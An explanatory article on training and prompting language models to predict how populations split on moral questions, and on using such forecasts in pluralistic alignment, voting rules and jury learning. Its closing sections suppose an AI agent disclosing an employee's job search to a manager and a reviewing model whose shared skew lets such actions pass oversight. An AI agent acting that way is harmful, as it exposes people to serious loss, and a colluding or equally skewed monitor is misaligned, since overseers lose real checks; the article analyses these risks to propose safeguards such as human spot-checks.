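The topic frequencies come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. The distribution centers on the overall frequencies, and a number called α controls how far a topic can differ from them. Russo and colleagues set α to 10 to allow moderate deviation. With no other information, that setting would allow large deviations. Autonomy's share, for example, would average 5.5% with a standard deviation of √(0.055 × 0.945 ÷ 11), or about 6.9 percentage points. But Russo and colleagues describe fitting the frequencies to each topic. If the fit uses the topic's own comments, the overall frequencies count for only as much as ten extra mentions, so a topic with thousands of mentions mostly keeps its own pattern.

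The average gap between the model's and commenters' shares was 22 percentage points for the panel of models and fell to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On the dilemmas with the least consensus, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of the values the models mentioned. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations didn't help, so the detail in the 60 values seems to matter.

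The method must do more than add noise, since random 50–50 verdicts would miss by about 25 points on average. But the 5-point gap is hard to believe. Even if a model's chance of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the human share on an evenly split dilemma, it would miss by about 7 points on average if it answered 32 times, the average number of judgments per dilemma. It would need about 64 answers to reduce the gap to 5 points. Unless the low-consensus dilemmas had around twice the usual number of judgments, the gap is smaller than independent answers should produce, so other researchers should try to reproduce it.

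Russo and colleagues also computed the value frequencies from all the explanations in their dataset, including those about the dilemmas they used to test the method. This probably gave the method only a small advantage, because each dilemma contributes little to the totals and the profiles contain no verdicts. A test on new dilemmas would show how large the advantage is.

The main practical obstacle is collecting the human data, because the method needs written explanations of moral judgments from the reference population, sorted by topic. Reddit has many such explanations, but only from its own users. To predict what Kenyans think, a researcher would first have to collect explanations from many Kenyans, and could ask for their verdicts at the same time.

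### Training on survey results

Surveys offer a more direct route because they already report the shares that a model should predict. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, answered by 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. Each training example consists of a group, a question and the share of the group that chose each answer.

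Training adjusts the model's token probabilities to reduce this loss, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = the sum over all answers of (share of people) × ln(share of people ÷ model's probability)

If people split 60–40 and the model's probabilities are 92–8, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.92) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.08), or about 0.39. If the model's probabilities are 50–50, the loss is only 0.02. As the model's probability for the minority answer approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. The penalty in human-feedback tuning is much smaller in that case, because it averages over the model's answers instead of people's. A model that started at 60–40 and dropped the minority answer altogether would have a penalty of only ln(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.51, before multiplying by β.

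Suh and colleagues trained four base models and tested them on 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, none of them from polls used in training. They also used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. These are the Wasserstein distances for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, averaged over the 22 groups:

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
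| Equal odds | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, training reduced the model's distance by 0.044, from 0.138. A fresh human sample had a distance of 0.031, so training closed about 41% of the 0.107 gap between them. On the General Social Survey, it closed about 50%. The three smaller models ended up almost as close, with distances of 0.096 to 0.106 on OpinionQA, so the survey data mattered more than the size of the model.

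Training also reduced the differences in how well the model predicted each group, which prompts alone had not done in OpinionQA. Llama 2 7B's distances from 19 groups defined by age, education, ideology and party ranged from 0.144 to 0.208 before training and from 0.092 to 0.115 afterward. The distance for very conservative people, the worst predicted group before training, fell from 0.208 to 0.107, slightly lower than the 0.111 for very liberal people.

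Training taught the model to use the group named in the prompt, not just to predict how Americans in general answer polls. Suh and colleagues tested this by naming one education group in the prompt and comparing the prediction with another group's answers. After training, the mismatch grew with the difference between the two groups' education levels, as it does between real groups. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

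The training target also matters. Suh and colleagues tested an older method, Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on text from different communities. On OpinionQA, it got the most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its predictions were at a distance of 0.285 from the distribution of people's answers, far worse than giving every answer equal odds.

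More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the distance of a second human sample. That would be about 80,000 questions. Pew runs about 20 of these polls a year, and the ones in SubPOP supplied about 60 usable questions each, so Pew alone would take more than 60 years to ask that many.

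### New countries and new questions

SubPOP covers only the United States. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions in 46 countries and tested them on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on 61 questions about politics that were left out of training. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions.

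Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score rose from 0.613 to 0.823 after training. On familiar questions, the trained model scored 0.881 in the African countries, none of which were included in the training. On unfamiliar questions, it scored 0.783 in those countries and 0.777 in the countries it had trained on. New questions were therefore harder for the model than new countries, and training on a country gave no advantage on new questions.

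Cao and colleagues also tested the trained model with the wrong country's name in the prompt. It still scored 0.786, keeping about four fifths of its improvement (0.173 out of 0.210). The model had mostly learned how answers to such questions are usually distributed, and much less about particular countries. The trained models' predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers did.

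Much of this improvement was available without any training. When Cao and colleagues asked the untrained Llama model for percentages, it scored 0.738. On unfamiliar questions in the 46 training countries, the untrained model scored 0.735 when asked for percentages, and the trained model scored 0.777. Someone who wants to predict answers to a new question may therefore gain little from training a model this small. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues report a comparison with the percentages stated by a leading model, which would show whether the training is worthwhile.

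Results on the World Values Survey don't show how well this method predicts moral judgments. Cao and colleagues put the survey's 35 questions about religious and ethical values in the set they used to monitor training, so there are no test scores for them.

### From opinions to dilemmas

The evidence that these methods carry over from opinions to moral dilemmas is weak. In SimBench, the leading models did best on polls of opinions and attitudes, and worse on the self-driving car dilemmas. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between predicting what people say they value and predicting what they choose. But the car dilemmas are unusual moral questions, and people answering them are also only saying what should happen.

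The models did very badly at predicting how people answer questionnaires about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies, often worse than if they had given every answer equal odds. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models against such attitudes makes them underestimate how common the attitudes are. If so, models may also underestimate how many people accept an act that companies train them to condemn.

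The wording of the prompts may explain part of the problem. SimBench told each model that it was a group of people and asked what percentage of "your group" would choose each answer, which mixes imitation with estimation. Wedgwood and colleagues tested the two separately, and three of their four models did better when simply asked for an estimate. An easy improvement to test would be to ask what percentage of people would accept the act, without assigning the model a role.

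Training faces a more basic difficulty with dilemmas, because people's judgments depend on the details. Schröder and colleagues changed people's ratings greatly by altering a word or even a letter, and polls rarely contain pairs of questions that would teach a model to notice such changes. Polls also ask about a limited number of topics in similar ways, so a new poll question often resembles an old one. Every new dilemma is in effect a new question, and Cao and colleagues' models did worst on new questions.

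The obvious remedy is to train on dilemmas. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, with 684,360 replies, before filtering. That is about seven posts for every training question in SubPOP. A team could use SubPOP's loss to train a model to predict the share of commenters who found each act acceptable, then test it on later posts. With about 30 replies per post, the shares would be noisy, but training can average out some of the noise. The model would predict the judgments of Reddit users. Showing that it predicts anyone else's would require verdicts on the same dilemmas from other populations.

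### People whom surveys seldom reach

Training on SubPOP closed about 45% of the gap between Llama 2 7B and a human sample for the four age groups in the test, even though the training data contained no age groups. But the people in those age groups weren't really new to the model, because they also belong to groups defined by sex, region and education, many of which the training data covered. Predicting the answers of a population that surveys have left out entirely is much harder.

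Even good surveys include few people from small groups. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one Pew poll. At that rate, a poll of 10,000 people would include about 70 Muslims, and an estimate that about 50% of them hold some view would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If a tenth of them were women under 30, the poll would include seven such women, too few to train or test a model. Hu and colleagues left combinations of traits out of SimBench for this reason, although they think a model's biases often appear in such combinations.

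On questions that divide demographic groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four other leading models in SimBench predicted the answers of specific groups less well than those of the whole population. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when groups were specified by how religious they were, compared with 1.2 points for gender. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably larger than usual. But moral questions often divide religious and secular people in this way, which makes the loss for religion a particular concern.

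Licensing restrictions kept some existing data out of SimBench, including the Asian Barometer and answers to moral questionnaires collected by the website YourMorals.org. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand supply 27.9% of SimBench's data, far more than their share of the world's population.

When a population has no survey data, a model can only extrapolate from other populations and from what outsiders have written about it. The estimate might be good. Cao and colleagues' results for African countries show that extrapolation can work when the question is familiar and the new countries resemble others in the data, but those countries had surveys to check the predictions against.

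### Finding errors where no survey exists

Accuracy on published surveys may overstate accuracy elsewhere, because the results may have been in a model's training data. Hu and colleagues think this had little effect on SimBench, because most of its data sits in specialized files and even the best models scored only about 60 on OpinionQA. But Pew also describes its findings in ordinary articles, from which a model could have learned roughly what share of people gave each answer to many questions. Polls taken after a model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

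A researcher can detect some errors without surveying anyone. If a model predicts that 70% of women, 60% of men and 50% of all adults accept an act, at least one of those figures is wrong, provided nearly all adults fall into one of the two groups. Reversing the order of the answer options should also leave the predicted percentages unchanged. Failing either check reveals an error, but a model can pass both and still be wrong. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they have learned from much of the same text and may share its stereotypes.

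Another approach is to leave whole regions out of training and use the error there to estimate the error in places without surveys. This assumes that places without surveys are no harder to predict than the regions left out. They could easily be harder, because countries with little survey data often also have less online text.

The most reliable check is to ask a small number of people about many dilemmas. Suppose a team asks 30 people about each of 100 contested dilemmas and compares their answers with the model's percentages. The average squared gap has two parts:

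average squared gap = average squared error of the model + average squared sampling error

If the average squared gap is 0.0225 (a typical gap of 15 points), sampling error accounts for about 0.25 ÷ 30, or 0.0083, of it. That leaves 0.0142, whose square root is 0.12, so the model's typical error is about 12 percentage points. The team needs only 3,000 answers for this estimate, 30 for each of 100 dilemmas. The same 30 people could judge every dilemma, but so small a group might be unrepresentative in the same way on all of them.

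This gives the model's typical error but doesn't identify the dilemmas on which it is badly wrong. Checking one prediction to within 5 points with 95% confidence would require about 385 people, which amounts to running the survey that the model was supposed to replace. How much error is tolerable depends on the use, and Meister and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for safe deployment. Even the small check requires a representative sample of the population, which is hardest to get for people surveys seldom reach.

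## Whether the distribution is the right thing to predict, and what can be decided from it

Even if a model could predict exactly what share of any population would accept an act, its developer would still have to decide how the model should use that number when a user asks for advice or an AI agent is about to act. People who want models to predict the distribution of judgments argue that a single verdict discards information. Their critics answer that a popular view can be wrong.

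### Three forms of pluralism

Much of the vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who define three forms of pluralism, or ways for a model to represent people who disagree. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an unwilling parent into a care home:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, including the case for respecting the parent's refusal and the case for keeping the parent safe. The "Overton window" is a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
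- A steerably pluralistic model answers as a chosen group or school of thought would, such as Catholics or utilitarians.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. If 60% of people would call the move wrong, so do 60% of the model's replies.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three categories.

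Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. Developers can also exclude answers, for instance on safety grounds. An Overton-pluralistic reply doesn't need to include percentages, so a view that 15% of people hold can appear beside one that 60% hold. This can create a false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

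By their definition, a model that gives every user the reply "about 60% of people would call this wrong" isn't distributionally pluralistic, because its replies don't vary. Yet that reply informs each user better than varying verdicts would.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional form mainly for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture. They don't want random variation where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support. Some later work has favored the Overton form, in which a single reply presents several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one small model to do this, while earlier systems combined several models.

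### Disagreement as information

Human-feedback tuning usually fits a model to the average preference and treats the variation around it as noise, but Sorensen and colleagues argue that the variation is informative. If 99% of people accept one act and 51% accept another, a majority vote labels both "acceptable", and a model trained on those labels can't learn that almost half of people don't accept the second.

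When people split 60–40 because they hold different values, asking ten thousand more of them only makes the estimate of that split more precise. If their disagreement were only noise, such as careless answers, asking more people would eventually reveal a consensus. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 625,000 judgments of 32,000 real-life anecdotes and kept the distribution of judgments for each one. They concluded that many of the anecdotes are naturally divisive.

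*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites similar evidence from content moderation. In earlier work, an average of over a third of annotators disagreed with any decision to call a comment toxic, even after the researchers allowed for noise in the labels. Classifiers of toxic comments scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.73 once the researchers took account of the annotators outside the majority.

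The loss is more serious when one model decides many cases. When a thousand human moderators decide cases, someone with a minority view will sometimes get a moderator who shares it. If one model replaces all of them and always gives the majority verdict, that person loses every time. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that such uniformity increases unfairness.

### Popular views that are wrong

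The best-known objection to learning morality from a tally of people's judgments comes from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticizes Delphi, a model built to predict American moral judgments. They compare Delphi to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but anyone could check it by weighing the ox, and there is no such check for a moral judgment. They point out that discrimination against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe, and that many people once accepted slavery.

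If there are moral truths, a large majority is good evidence of them only if there is already some reason to trust people on the question. This follows from a result by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. People who grew up with the same laws, schools and churches don't judge independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among people who do.

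Talat and colleagues also object to what they call "populism without democracy". Moral views improve through argument and dissent, they say, but a model trained on the judgments of one period repeats them to millions of users, who can't argue with the people who made them.

A model that matches a population will also reproduce its prejudices, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. In the World Values Survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always" (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*). A distributionally pluralistic model for Tajikistan would therefore say that wife-beating is never justifiable in fewer than a quarter of its replies.

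Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers. That could work, but a developer who rules out "sometimes justifiable" for Tajikistan relies on a moral standard that didn't come from the distribution.

### Do less Western models conflict more with human rights?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether making models less WEIRD has a cost. They had five models answer the World Values Survey and measured how closely the answers matched those of people in each country. Then three models checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. The first row of this table shows how strongly a model's similarity to a country's people was associated with the country being Western. The other rows show the percentage of answers that conflicted with each document:

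| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with Western countries | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. In one of these answers, Llama 3 and BLOOM both agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

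The figures of 2% and 4% fit a comparison with GPT-4, which had the lowest rate of conflicts for every document. Zhou and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 the most WEIRD of the five models, but its rate on the Universal Declaration was only 0.1 percentage points lower than Qwen's and 1.7 points lower than BLOOM's, or about five answers on a survey of about 280 questions. BLOOM also had fewer conflicts than GPT-3.5 with all three regional charters. The five models differ in size, age and tuning as well as culture, so this is weak evidence that less Western models give answers that conflict more with human rights.

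At least one of the conflicts was over a factual judgment rather than a moral view. One survey question was how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the checkers counted this as a violation of political rights, although saying that a government blocks its opponents doesn't mean approving of it.

### A forecast as evidence

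A natural reply to the critics is that a forecast of people's moral judgments can be evidence of what they believe without settling what is right. A charity campaigning against wife-beating would benefit from knowing that only 23% of people in Tajikistan reject it outright, and a model that overstated that figure would be less useful.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* takes a similar position, presenting Delphi as predicting people's judgments. Talat and colleagues respond that Delphi outputs statements like "It's wrong", which tell the user how to act whatever Delphi's makers intended. But they accept that a representative collection of judgments might help describe a population's ethical views if researchers justified the method by comparing it with surveys and experiments.

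The wording of the output therefore matters. A statement such as "About 70% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" names a population, can be checked by asking its members, and does not imply that they are right.

How much such a forecast should influence a decision depends on the question. If a visitor to India wants to know whether eating with the left hand is rude, local people's judgments nearly settle it, since rudeness depends on what they find offensive. If a company wants to reuse its customers' photographs, a forecast can show how many would feel betrayed, which is one consideration among several. The number of people who approve of slavery is almost no evidence of whether it is permissible.

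Talat and colleagues' concern about responsibility still applies when a model outputs a percentage. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgments do not control which new cases a model applies them to. A company that blocks a user's request because "most people would object" has made its own decision and should answer for it.

Talat and colleagues also doubt that machines need to make moral judgments to be safe. A seat belt protects passengers without understanding ethics. Similarly, a developer can require an AI agent to ask before it deletes files or spends money, and the agent can follow this rule without predicting anyone's moral judgment.

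### From shares to an action

Suppose people split 60–40 on whether an act is acceptable, and a model has to give one verdict. If it draws the verdict at random in those proportions, the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If it always gives the majority verdict, the chance is 60%.

The majority verdict never does worse on this measure. If p is the consensus level, its advantage is:

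advantage = p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives each answer as often as people do will agree with individual people less often than a model that always gives the majority answer, unless people split evenly or all agree. The gap is largest at a 75–25 split, where it is 12.5 percentage points.

Fairness is still an argument for varying the answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that any single answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations, so always giving the same one may be unfair. This argument is more convincing for essays than for decisions, which should be the same when the facts are the same.

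*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that people wouldn't, on balance, prefer the results of any other lottery. An option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote gets a probability of 100%. So when people split 60–40 between two options, even this method of voting by lottery always chooses the majority's option, rather than choosing the minority's 40% of the time.

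The right action also depends on the stakes. Suppose 60% of people would accept an agent sending a blunt email on a user's behalf, and 60% would accept the agent permanently deleting a former employee's files. If the email offends someone, an apology may be enough, but nobody can restore the files. It could therefore be reasonable for the agent to send the email but ask a person before deleting the files, even though the same share of people accept each action.

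### Whose judgments count, and how much

Suppose 30% of people in a country of 1.4 billion and 90% of people in a country of 10 million accept an act. If each country counts equally, acceptance is (30% + 90%) ÷ 2, or 60%. If each person counts equally, 429 million of 1.41 billion people accept the act, which is about 30%. The majority verdict is therefore "acceptable" or "unacceptable" depending on whether countries or people are weighted equally.

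Researchers can choose how to weight different populations without noticing. The World Values Survey interviews about as many people in a small country as in a large one, so simply pooling the answers weights countries almost equally. Pooling votes from r/AmITheAsshole gives most of the weight to young North Americans.

Weighting people equally lets a few large countries decide for everyone, while weighting countries equally gives each person in the smaller country 140 times as much influence. Another option is to count those the decision affects. Conitzer and colleagues start from this group and note that someone would have to represent members who can't easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals. They also ask whether the democratic norm of counting everyone equally should apply to AI, since some evaluators are more experienced than others and some just repeat other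 people's views.

Developers could avoid choosing one set of weights by building a separate model for each country. But a country's majority can still overrule its minorities. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and could conflict with one another.

### One set of opinions, three decisions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three established voting methods produce three different results. Here it is, applied to an AI agent that discovers its user is overcharging a client. The agent could refuse to continue, warn the user or tell the client, and 23 people rank these options:

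| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refuse | Warn | Tell |
| 4 | Refuse | Tell | Warn |
| 9 | Warn | Tell | Refuse |
| 4 | Tell | Refuse | Warn |
| 2 | Tell | Warn | Refuse |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. "Tell" wins with 25 points, ahead of "warn" with 24 and "refuse" with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates "tell", which has the fewest first choices. "Refuse" then beats "warn" by 12 to 11.
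- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. "Refuse" beats "warn" 12–11, "warn" beats "tell" 13–10, and "tell" beats "refuse" 15–8, so the majorities form a circle. The method ignores the narrowest of these results, and "warn" wins.

A model that predicted all 23 rankings perfectly would still leave the agent's developer to choose the method, and with it the action.

The list of options can also change the result. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and each gets 26%, the Indian restaurant has the most votes. Similarly, if 52% of people call an act wrong, but a moral survey splits that answer into "wrong because it is dishonest" and "wrong because it hurts someone", the most common answer could become "acceptable".

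Developers who use human-feedback tuning already rely on a voting rule, knowingly or not. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the standard way of training a reward model ranks replies exactly as a Borda count would, favoring replies that do well on average against the alternatives. When developers first reduce the raters' choices to a majority label for each pair of replies, as many do, the ranking instead depends on how many of these comparisons a reply wins, however narrowly.

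Suppose a blunt reply beats each of three others by 51% to 49%. A more diplomatic reply loses to the blunt one but beats the remaining two by 90% to 10%. The diplomatic reply has higher average support, at 76% compared with 51%, so it wins under a Borda count. With majority labels, the blunt reply wins by three victories to two.

### Protecting a strongly opposed minority

Majority rule ignores how much people care. Suppose ten people rate two actions from 0 to 10. Six rate Action X at 8 and four rate it at 1, while all ten rate Action Y at 5.

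| Rule | Action X | Action Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people who prefer it | 6 | 4 | X |
| Average rating | 5.2 | 5.0 | X |
| Geometric mean | 3.5 | 5.0 | Y |
| Lowest rating | 1.0 | 5.0 | Y |

The last three rules belong to one family, which Sorensen and colleagues propose for combining the judgments of a chosen group:

score = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The number α sets how much the score penalizes unequal ratings. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. The score approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and the lowest rating as α grows without limit. A developer who wants to protect minorities who strongly object to an action would choose a high α, but then one very unhappy person could block an action that everyone else wants.

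The main difficulty is that most distributions of judgments don't contain the ratings these rules need. A yes-or-no question can show that people split 6–4, but not how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person compares two options once, an indifferent population can produce the same results as one split evenly into two strongly opposed camps. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. Surveys meant to guide an AI's decisions should therefore ask how strongly people object.

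Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators whose honest ratings of a reply are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that this evaluator wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever the first evaluator reports. But the median of the ten ratings of Action X is 8, so using it would again ignore the four people who object. Some strong objections come from prejudice, and no formula that uses only the ratings can identify them.

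### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues think that someone designing a system to make contested decisions needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree. Their method, jury learning, trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian American and Black members. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, predicts each member's rating and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

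In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for detecting toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as a large existing dataset would have supplied by default, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. With these juries, the system's decisions changed on 14% of comments. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

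The method can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one member is enough, the decision depends heavily on who was chosen, and a person should probably review the case.

Jury learning makes explicit whose judgments count, which is an advantage over a majority vote among whoever happened to label the data. It can't show that the choice of jurors is fair, and a developer could pick a jury to get a desired result. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, and they will be least reliable for groups with few annotators.

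### Reporting the split or asking a person

A model that gives advice can often avoid these choices by reporting how people divide and why. The user then decides and can ignore the majority. An agent that has to act can't do this, but it can refer contested cases to a person.

People may not look closely at contentious cases if they see only percentages. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reviewed more of these cases themselves when they saw what appeared to be an AI's arguments for the competing options than when they saw only a distribution.

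Referral also depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and its developer refers every action with a predicted consensus level below 0.70 to a human reviewer. If 3% of the actions fall below that threshold, reviewers have 300 cases a day. But if the forecasts are typically off by 12 percentage points, and the errors follow a bell curve, an action with a predicted level of 0.80 has about a 20% chance of having a true level below 0.70. Raising the threshold catches more of these cases but gives reviewers more work.

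The reviewers' own views matter too. If they are all young employees at one American company, the people deciding the difficult cases come from a narrower population than the one whose judgments the model was meant to predict.

### When one model judges another

Suppose an AI agent that manages an office's email learns that an employee is looking for another job and is about to tell the employee's manager. A second model reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. It correctly predicts that 55% of office workers would accept the disclosure and 45% would object, and that most of the objectors would object strongly because the employee could be fired.

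Under majority rule, the reviewing model lets the message through. A rule that protects strongly opposed minorities would probably stop it. Logging the split would help the company change its policy later, but wouldn't help this employee. Referring the case to a person is the best choice, because the message isn't urgent and nobody can take it back. For a minor and reversible action, such as rescheduling a meeting without asking, majority rule is good enough and takes much less work.

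The reviewer's prediction could also be wrong in the same direction as the agent's judgment. Kirgis found that many models treat disloyalty more leniently than Americans do. If the agent and the reviewer share this skew, the agent will reveal secrets that most people would keep, and the reviewer will approve.

Suppose the skew leads the agent to take ten actions that most of the affected people would condemn. A reviewer that misses a fifth of bad actions, and whose errors are independent of the agent's, would approve about two of them. A reviewer with the same skew could approve all ten. Because the agent tends to take actions it already judges acceptable, a reviewer that shares its skew receives a disproportionate number of the cases it is likely to get wrong, and its agreement with the agent can look like independent confirmation.

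Adding more models may not help much, because leading models' moral reasons overlap with one another far more than people's do. The human-rights study has a similar problem, because the three models that checked the answers (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) were among the five it tested. GPT-4 had the fewest violations, possibly in part because it was one of the judges.

Zhou and colleagues compared the checkers with human judgments on 150 answers and found 91% accuracy. But the checkers found violations in about 14% of answers, and if that is close to the true rate, a checker that never reported a violation would already be about 86% accurate. Most of the checkers' errors were in cases where the two human annotators disagreed with each other.

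Referring only contested cases won't catch errors that come from a shared skew, because the reviewing model may confidently predict that nearly everyone would approve. Asking the model what share of the affected people would object, instead of asking for its own verdict, should help somewhat. Models can often estimate views that differ from their default answers, though those estimates are also skewed.

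A better safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the actions the reviewer approved. If one in 100 approvals is a serious mistake, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. These people should come from the population the agent's actions affect, because people who share the models' skew would approve the same mistakes.
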